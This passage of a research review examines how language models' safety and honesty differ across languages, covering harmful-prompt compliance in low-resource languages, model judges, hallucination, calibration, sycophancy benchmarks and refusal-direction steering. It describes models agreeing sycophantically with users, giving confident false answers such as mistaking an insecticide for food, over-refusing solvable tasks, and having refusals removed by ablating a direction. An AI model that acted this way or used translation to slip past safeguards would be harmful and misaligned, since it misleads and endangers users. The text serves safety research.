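Whether a request is harmful can also depend on where the user lives. In the joint test by national institutes, the Canadian team assessed Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Vij and colleagues explain that the copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there. An evaluator would need to know the local law to notice this.

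### Answers from a model that did not understand

A model that is weak in a language can fail to give harmful help even when it doesn't refuse. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4's answers to harmful prompts in lower-resource languages were more often harmful and also less relevant.

Researchers then have to decide how to score irrelevant answers, and this choice can affect the result more than the model's behaviour does. Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 harmful prompts, complies with 15 of them, and produces nonsense for the 40 it doesn't understand. Its compliance rate is 15% if nonsense counts as safe, 25% if nonsense is excluded, and 55% if everything other than a refusal counts as compliance. The judge's instructions in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) count incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe. That is defensible for measuring how much harm reaches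 the user, but it can make a model with weak safety training look safe because its language skills are also weak.

Zhang and colleagues excluded invalid answers and then ran a separate check on Grok, since it might have looked safer outside English because it misunderstood the language. GPT-4.1-mini flagged answers where Grok seemed not to have understood the language. These made up 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, and 4% in Javanese alone. Excluding them raised the unsafe rate in Javanese only slightly, from 15.4% to 16.1%. The unsafe rate in English was still about 6 to 10 points higher than in the other three languages.

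The check rules out obvious incomprehension but would miss subtler misreadings, because it counted any answer that engaged with the content at all as genuine. It also provides little evidence about weaker models. For the 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers in Hmong were mostly unclear, a correction changes the result completely.

### One answer per prompt

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that 18% to 28% of prompts flipped in this way when the settings or random seed changed. In their own simulation, a single underlying trait drove all the responses, yet the main pattern accounted for only 24% of the variation when each prompt got one answer, compared with 73% when each got ten.

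Taking one answer per prompt adds noise to an average compliance rate but does not bias it. The noise matters most for small test sets and for claims about individual prompts. Some other measures are biased, including a bypass rate like Migone's if it is computed from one answer per language. If every prompt gets an unsafe answer 20% of the time in both languages, that bypass rate would be 20% even though there is no gap between the languages.

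In the Stanford data, more prompts got a mix of safe and unsafe answers across repeated tries in low-resource languages than in English. A single run therefore probably understates what a persistent user could obtain in those languages. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten independent attempts. Vij and colleagues used one run per language after repeat runs in a few languages looked consistent, but they recommend several runs in every language.

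### Model judges in other languages

Few research teams can read ten languages, so most use a language model to grade the answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that did this in multilingual or low-resource settings. It finds that they commonly relied on a single model as judge and tended to trust its grades too much.

A judge that misses harm makes a language look safer than it is. In the joint test, the judge's most common error was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers a later joint test, also found model judges more lenient than people. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports the worst figures, with GPT-4o catching only about 22% of the unsafe Arabic answers and being right about half the time overall.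 If the judge misses more harm in Arabic than in English, the measured safety gap will be too small.

A judge that fails to recognise refusals has the opposite effect. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two refusal detectors on answers in ten African languages. The baseline detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the languages. The project's own detector found more, perhaps partly because it could read long answers without cutting them off. Both detectors found more refusals in English, so a gap remained, but the baseline had exaggerated it.

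It is not entirely clear how much worse judges get outside English. The figures below, from Zhang and colleagues, are kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond what chance would produce. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Language | GPT-5.2 and human graders | Three model judges with each other |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Korean | 1.00 | 0.80 |
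| Swahili | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Thai | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The three model judges agreed least in Javanese and Bengali, which fits the worry about low-resource languages. The comparison with human graders is weaker evidence because it covers only 30 answers per language. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the graders used Google Translate for the other languages. The perfect score in Swahili therefore reflects agreement with people who were reading machine translations.

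The joint test had more human checking, and its judge's rate of disagreement with human annotators didn't follow resource level. The judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges usually matched human labels on more than 85% of answers, though agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's kappa with bilingual annotators was about 0.64 across 12 South Asian languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found better agreement when the judge chose only between safe and unsafe than when it gave finer grades.

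The average kappa of about 0.3 reported in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) is too pessimistic a measure of how consistently LLM judges work across languages. The study gave five models the same answers to judge in up to 20 languages per task and measured whether each model's verdicts matched across languages. Results were particularly poor in low-resource languages. But all the answers were correct, so a good judge would say "correct" nearly every time, and kappa can be very low when one label dominates, even if most verdicts match. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of 0.14. The tasks were also general ones, such as translation and summarising, and none involved safety grading.

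How closely judge models agree depends on what they are asked to decide. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models graded the same answers in English and five other languages. On violence and other overt harms, the judges agreed closely about whether an answer was a refusal, scoring 0.89 to 0.93 in every language on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement about whether the answer was safe was lower, falling from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. For advice and decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, agreement about safety was around zero in all six languages, including English, so the problem there is the meaning of "safe" and has little to do with language. Refusal rates are therefore easier to compare across languages than unsafe rates, but they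 are less informative, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

Two simple checks catch different errors. Grading the answers with a second judge shows how much the results depend on the first. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, which is only 3.1 percentage points but a relative increase of nearly half. Translating the answers into English and grading them again tests whether the judge struggles with the language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did this for Chinese answers, among others, and the average score changed by only about 0.01. These checks can fail if the judges make the same mistakes or the translation removes the harm, so native speakers still need to grade a sample. Choosing a judge that scores well on general tests in the language does not replace these checks.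 In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model that ranked best on a Korean knowledge test was the worst judge of safety in Korean.

### Whether English-written prompts explain the reversal

The MultiJail prompts were written in English, with English slang and American references. They may work better in English, so the reversal may reflect the prompts more than the models.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that translation caused the reversal. First, if translation made the prompts unfamiliar to the models, their answers should be less safe outside English, but in the reversal they are safer. Second, all the models received the same prompts, so a fault in the prompts should not affect Grok and DeepSeek but leave most other model families unaffected. Third, translation quality explains only about 1% of τ.

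The first reply depends on the assumption that unfamiliar wording always weakens safety, but such wording could also make a prompt less effective, for instance by drawing a vaguer answer that the grader marks as safe. In about 41% of the prompt-specific gaps in the fitted model, models are safer in the other language than expected. The third reply concerns how faithful the translations are, but even a faithful translation can be less effective than the original prompt. The replication on XSafety doesn't rule this out either, because its prompts were also written in English.

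The second reply is much stronger, though not quite decisive. How often a model gives unsafe answers may depend mainly on how well the prompt works if the model rarely refuses, but on its safety training if it often refuses, so the same English-written prompts could affect the two kinds of model differently. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language. A prompt that had only become less effective would more likely get a vague answer than a refusal.

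So Grok's reversal on these prompts is probably real. It is still unclear whether it would hold for requests that Swahili or Bengali speakers actually write, and Zhang and colleagues accept that only matched prompts written natively in each language would fully resolve this. A simple version of that test would be to translate harmful requests originally written in Swahili into English and check whether Grok still complies more often in English.

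## False answers and agreement with the user in low-resource languages

A model that refuses harmful requests can still give dangerous advice by getting facts wrong. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never complied with harmful prompts. But in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked it in Hausa about everyday substances and got answers that could lead to poisoning. When asked about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, a common insecticide, the model described moringa leaf, a nutritious food. It mistook *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison, for a locust and began listing its nutritional content. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the two substances as toxic.

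The model stated a falsehood, gave no sign that it was unsure of the word, and accepted the user's premise that the substance was good for health. The first failure may be plain ignorance, but the other two are closer to dishonesty. The model failed in the same three ways when Inuwa-Dutse asked when farmers should plant spaghetti, and it recommended early May.

Inuwa-Dutse argues that the model's safeguards weaken when users thank or praise it in Hausa, because training rewarded fluent engagement over truth. The study doesn't compare conversations with and without thanks, or Hausa with English, so the claim is speculative. A simpler explanation that fits the transcripts is that the model didn't know what the words meant. In that case it should have answered "I don't know", as Inuwa-Dutse also points out.

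### False statements

The best evidence for separating ignorance from untruthfulness comes from Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024), in *Uhura*. Professional translators put two English tests into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One consists of school science questions for ages 8 to 13. The other is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a popular misconception as the answer. The science scores show roughly whether a model can read the language and recall simple facts, which helps in interpreting the TruthfulQA scores. The African columns are averages over the six languages:

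| Model | Science, English | Science, African | TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 27.2% | 59.9% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 95.0% | 42.9% | 73.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4 | 94.9% | 49.5% | 81.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.9% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| o1-preview | 99.5% | 92.4% | 82.5% | 69.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B scores within two points of chance (about 25%) on the science questions in every language except Swahili. Its low TruthfulQA score is therefore almost no evidence about its honesty, because the model can barely read the questions. By contrast, o1-preview clearly can read them, yet it loses 13 points on TruthfulQA and only 7 on science. Something other than basic comprehension is therefore probably affecting the stronger models' TruthfulQA scores.

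Lower TruthfulQA scores in these languages need not reflect dishonesty. The science questions are so easy that models may answer them correctly despite a moderate loss of comprehension. TruthfulQA questions are harder to translate because they often depend on exact wording and on American or European references, and some had no natural equivalent. The models are also two years old, and newer ones improved quickly even within the group tested. In Hausa, GPT-4 answered 24.6% of the science questions correctly, while o1-preview answered 90.8%.

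Another way to take ignorance out of the picture is to hand the model the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. A small classifier then flagged any part of the model's answer that the article didn't support. This is the MultiWikiQHalluA benchmark, and it measures faithfulness to a text rather than knowledge of the world. The share of answers with at least one flagged token (a word or piece of a word) was:

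| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The 60% figure comes from a model far smaller than those behind most chatbots. The larger models do much better, but the classifier still flags many more of their answers in Icelandic than in English. Some of the difference may come from the classifier itself, which was trained on answers that GPT-5-mini had deliberately falsified. Its accuracy was about 90% in both Danish and German, so the gap between those two languages is probably real. Thoresen and Smart give no accuracy figure for Icelandic and warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. Tokenizers also tend to split text in these languages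 into more pieces, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

Studies of longer answers conflict on whether models make more errors in low-resource languages. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and checked them against Wikipedia. Error rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covers 30 languages and six families of open models, and finds no apparent correlation between the error rate and the size of a language's digital footprint. Models made more errors in total in high-resource languages, but only because their answers were longer. This is evidence against a gap, but the researchers checked their automatic detector against human labels in only five languages, all high-resource. If the detector misses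 more errors in the other languages, it would hide a gap.

*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports far more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin across six models. I put little weight on this result.

The conversations were everyday small talk that GPT-3.5 had translated from English, and the study counts off-topic replies as hallucinations. When a speaker asked in Hindi how old someone's children were, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help, which is unhelpful but not false. Scores for factual consistency were about 90% or higher in all three languages. The scores that differed measure whether a reply follows from a reference reply, but small talk allows many good replies, so a good reply can score low.

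### Confidence and abstention

A model that lacks knowledge can still be honest by showing that it is unsure. Researchers test this by checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

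*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in eight model families on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group has an error of 20 points. Llama 3's error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3 (12.1% and 13.7%), which was trained on text in 119 languages, and Olmo3's error was slightly higher in English.

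The direction of a calibration error matters as much as its size, because overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence for someone relying on the answer. Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. Llama 3's error in Yoruba was only 8.2%, lower than in French, but it got just 27.4% of the Yoruba questions right, close to what guessing would give. A model that guesses with low confidence is well calibrated but not useful. A better measure is how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. For Llama 3, this was 80% in English and 58% in Yoruba. A score of 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. On a second test covering 122 languages, this measure tended to be higher for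 languages with a larger share of web text (a rank correlation of 0.66).

Users normally see a model's wording, not these probabilities. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often confidently worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, which is not a low-resource language. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 39% across languages, and the model's confident answers were about as accurate as its hedged ones.

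Some of the missing information exists inside the model. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activations of four Mistral and Llama models to predict whether an answer was wrong. On questions about the capitals of places, the models' average accuracy was 58% lower in Hindi than in English, 64% lower in Bengali and 66% lower in Urdu. The classifier's score fell by only 10%, 6% and 11%, respectively.

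These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because accuracy can fall to zero, whereas a detector that guesses still scores 50 out of 100. The detector scored 79 in English, so falling to the level of guessing would be a loss of only 37%. Measured by its margin over guessing, it lost about 16% to 30% on the capitals, still far less than the models did. But on multiple-choice exam questions in Bengali, the models and the detector each lost roughly half of their margin or slightly more. The detector therefore seems more resilient than the models on simple factual recall, but not on exam questions.

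The detectors also need examples in the language. One version trained only on English fell from 80 in English to about 52 in Urdu on the capitals task, barely better than chance. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which multilingual examples also partly improved calibration. A modest set of questions with checked answers in a language could therefore help a developer warn users about errors, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

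A model can answer the same factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named the seat of Irion County in English and German but gave wrong towns in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The fact was in the model, but questions in those three languages didn't retrieve it. *MKA* (2025) uses these differences by translating a question into several other languages, translating the answers back and checking whether they agree. If they don't, the model can abstain.

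By default, models often fail to abstain from tasks they can't do reliably. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) explicitly allowed models to refuse such tasks, but they still produced poor translations and text in the wrong language, and claimed to support languages they couldn't reliably identify. More abstention isn't always better, though. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. Models adapted to a particular language flagged more of the unsolvable problems in that language, but also rejected more of the solvable ones, much as over-refusing models reject harmless requests.

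Recent frontier models can be much more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a deliberately hard factual test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. That is a good record on questions it mostly couldn't answer, but these averages don't show whether it was equally cautious in every language. Caution can also decline between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more correct and more incorrect answers.

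### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest multilingual test of sycophancy. It covers six open models, 38 languages and 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic in each language, or 1.1 million items in all. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft.

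The models don't write any answers. The researchers supply two, one that agrees with the user and one that declines or disagrees, and calculate how probable the model finds each:

S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer made up of N tokens, t₁ to t_N. Dividing by N stops longer answers from scoring lower just because they are longer. If the agreeing answer has the higher score, the item counts as sycophantic, however small the margin. The sycophancy rate is the share of such items:

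| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from training | Gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
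| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

Shah and colleagues reasonably chose this method because models write some of these languages so badly that nobody could tell agreement from gibberish. But the method has a similar problem. A model that can't tell the two answers apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and the six rates for the last group of languages (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) average 48%.

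Guessing could explain the whole gap if it happened often enough, even if none of the three models were more inclined to agree in these five languages. Suppose Llama 3.1 behaves as it does in high-resource languages, except that on some items it can't distinguish the answers and is effectively equally likely to pick either. If that happens on 43% of items, its rate rises from 24.1% to 35.2%, which is the whole gap. The same calculation gives about 55% of items for Gemma 3 and about 80% for Qwen 2.5.

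Three models have agreement rates of 55% to 57%, which random choice can't explain. Shah and colleagues also report that several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. These rates could reflect real agreement with the user, or they could come from the wording. The agreeing answers in the published examples open with "Yes" and echo the user's phrases, and a model may assign high probability to repeated words even in a language it barely understands. Shah and colleagues don't report scoring the same pairs of answers after an unrelated prompt. If a model still preferred the agreeing answers after that prompt, its preference would have little to do with the user's opinion. Two bilingual annotators per language checked the translations, but this only tests whether people can understand the sentences and doesn't establish that the models can.

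The same doubt applies to the study's finding that the gap is about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones. For Qwen 2.5, the gap was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 on topics such as entertainment and diet. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection where it is most needed. But a model that can't understand the text can't treat dangerous topics differently either, so poor comprehension would produce much the same pattern.

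Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M have nearly the same rates in high- and low-resource languages, while Mistral's rate almost doubles on the same translated prompts, so bad translations can't be the main reason for Mistral's rise. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian, and Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M have training and tokenizers suited to that region's languages. Both get worse in the five languages nearly absent from training, Sarvam-M dramatically. Shah and colleagues see this as causal evidence that tokenizer fertility (the number of pieces into which a tokenizer splits a word) drives the effect. The models differ in too many other ways to establish that, but the comparison suggests that coverage of a language matters more than a model's size.

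Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separate ignorance from sycophancy in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, though only in six well-resourced languages. They first asked models multiple-choice questions without pressure, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Most people disagree with that answer." A model that abandons a correct answer is yielding to pressure despite apparently having the relevant knowledge, while one that abandons a wrong answer probably lacked it.

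Llama 3.1 8B mostly fell into the second group, abandoning a wrong answer in 41% to 42% of trials and a correct one in 23% to 32%. Giving way sometimes helped, because 40% to 45% of the abandoned wrong answers became correct ones. Qwen 2.5 7B was most sycophantic in English, its best language, where it gave up 63% to 64% of its correct answers. In Japanese, its weakest, it gave up 10% to 25%. This conflicts with the idea that sycophancy simply rises as a model's command of the language falls. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 21% to 23% of its correct answers on average, with small differences between languages.

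*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) reports how often three older commercial models agreed with 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, each attributed to a friend of the user. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% in Arabic and 18% in English, and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 21% and 3%. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most in French and Chinese. Agreement with a contested opinion isn't necessarily sycophancy, since a model might favour different positions in different languages. But the opinions included views for and against, and GPT-4o mini didn't disagree with any of them in Arabic, which looks more like avoiding disagreement than holding a consistent position. None of the six languages tested is low-resource, so sycophancy can differ between languages even without a shortage of text.

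One of the remedies Pokharel and Agrawal also tried was telling a model to translate the question into English, reason in English and answer in the original language. This cut the share of correct answers it abandoned by 16 to 34 percentage points. It might help in a low-resource language that the model reads well but reasons in poorly. It would not have helped with the insecticide in Hausa, because a model that mistook *fiya-fiya* for moringa would have made the same mistake when translating into English.

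## Whether the model recognises harm but fails to refuse

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Amharic, its internal state may not mark the Amharic request as harmful, or may mark it too weakly to trigger a refusal. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the repairs differ. The first failure calls for improving the model's command of the language, while a few dozen examples might be enough to correct the second.

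### The harmfulness direction

To test whether a model recognises harm but fails to refuse, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. For each token, a layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the points for harmful prompts lie in one part of the space and those for harmless prompts in another, the model holds information that distinguishes them.

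The standard method averages the activations for a set of harmful prompts (μ_H) and a set of harmless ones (μ_N), subtracts the second average from the first, and scales the result to length 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

This is the harmfulness direction. Any new prompt x then gets a harmfulness score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt, and the dot product measures how far h(x) lies along v. A high score means the prompt resembles the harmful ones.

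Many papers call v the refusal direction, because pushing activations along it makes a model refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction makes a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's gpt-oss, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If recognising harm and refusing are largely separate steps, a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse.

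### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed the refusal direction separately in several languages. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of English prompts and machine translations into 13 other languages, of which only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. The directions were roughly parallel. Removing the English direction from the activations made models refuse far less in every language tested, which shows that refusal in other languages also depends on it.

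Even so, the models complied with most harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap:

| Model | Separation: English | German | Yoruba | Compliance: English | German | Yoruba |
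|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

This explanation doesn't fit Yoruba very well. In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts separate better in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama complies with harmful prompts about 24 times as often in Yoruba. A more helpful finding from the same study is that the harmful prompts that models answered lay between the harmless prompts and the refused ones, as one would expect if the models had registered the harm too weakly.

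### A lower score against the same threshold

A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Suppose, in this invented example, that a model refuses any prompt that scores above 3.5. In English, harmful prompts average 6 and harmless ones 1, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In another language, the averages are 3 and −0.5, with the same spread.

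| Language | Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Other language | 3.5 | 31% | 0% |
| Other language | 1.25 | 96% | 4% |

In the other language, a randomly chosen harmful prompt still scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. But the average harmful prompt now scores below the English threshold, so the model refuses only 31% of harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to 1.25, midway between the average harmful and harmless scores, raises this to 96% without changing how the model scores prompts.

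*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. It extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the three models in the table of separation scores. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group, so they weren't refusing at random.

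Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected by chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, and the researchers also had to push activations further along the direction to restore refusal in those languages.

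This is good evidence that the models hold usable information about harm in these languages, but "recognises harm" may overstate what they do. The harmful prompts come from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harm. A model could give a request a high score because of a few words about weapons, without identifying what the user wanted.

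A harder test pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, ran this test on Sarvam-30B, an open model. In its middle layers, the direction for each of five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. But the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was only about 60% to 67% of the distance in English, similar to the smaller distance in the invented example. Sarvam-30B is a favourable case because its developer trained it for English and the major languages of India.

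*Minionese*, which also pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, reports less encouraging results for general-purpose models. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts was stable in the two best-resourced tiers but declined from the third tier onwards in all three models, and it did not recover in later layers. Most failures were "mixed", meaning that the model represented the harm but the refusal signal fell short of the threshold. Both explanations can therefore be partly right about the same model and language.

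### Recalibration with a few examples

If harmful prompts mostly score too low, a developer could correct for the shift. Aziz and colleagues do this in three steps, without changing the model's weights:

1. They compute a harmfulness direction in each of the ten high-resource languages and combine them into a ten-number summary of any prompt's activations.
2. They train a simple classifier on these summaries, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and use the same data to set its threshold.
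3. When the classifier flags a prompt, they push the model's activations along the harmfulness direction as it writes its answer. They adjust the activations for other prompts to limit over-refusal.

They score the result by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score zero. The averages for the six low-resource languages are:

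| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The best competing method, CAST, averaged 33.6 with the same data, which was no better than the unmodified models. The new method's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is therefore more informative than its lead over CAST. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed in the four languages that the test covers.

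The target-language examples made little difference to Qwen and Gemma but were essential for Llama, which got worse without them. The examples don't always need to be in the language the classifier will be used on. For Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked about as well on the other five. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.80 to 0.63. A developer working with Gemma might therefore cover several languages with one small set of examples, but would still need test prompts in each language to check that this works.

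The repaired models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts, and not always for the same reason:

| Model | Harmful prompts still not refused | Of these, missed by the classifier | Of these, flagged but still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 94% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Better calibration could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but only a minority of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts for Qwen, but Qwen refused only 32% of all harmful prompts. Some of its other responses may not be harmful, because the grader counted garbled text as a failure to refuse.

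PolyRefuse consists of machine translations, so Aziz and colleagues also tested the method on IndoSafety's harmful prompts, which native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of these prompts. These results are encouraging for requests with local references. However, IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly refuse similar but harmless requests.

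The method also needs access to the model's activations. Developers can use it on their own models, and anyone can use it on an open model, but a local organisation with access only to a commercial chatbot can't use it.

### Languages where little of the English signal appears

Two other studies report that the English direction captures much less in some languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The team machine-translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a localised version of each prompt. For Twi, the team also adapted a small set of community-written English prompts to Ghanaian settings.

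To measure how much of the English signal carries over, they take the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English (r_en) and in the other language (r_other), without scaling either to length 1:

retained share = (r_en · r_other) ÷ (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts move as far along the English direction as they do in English. Zero means no movement along it, and a negative share means movement the wrong way. For literal translations, the results were:

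| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
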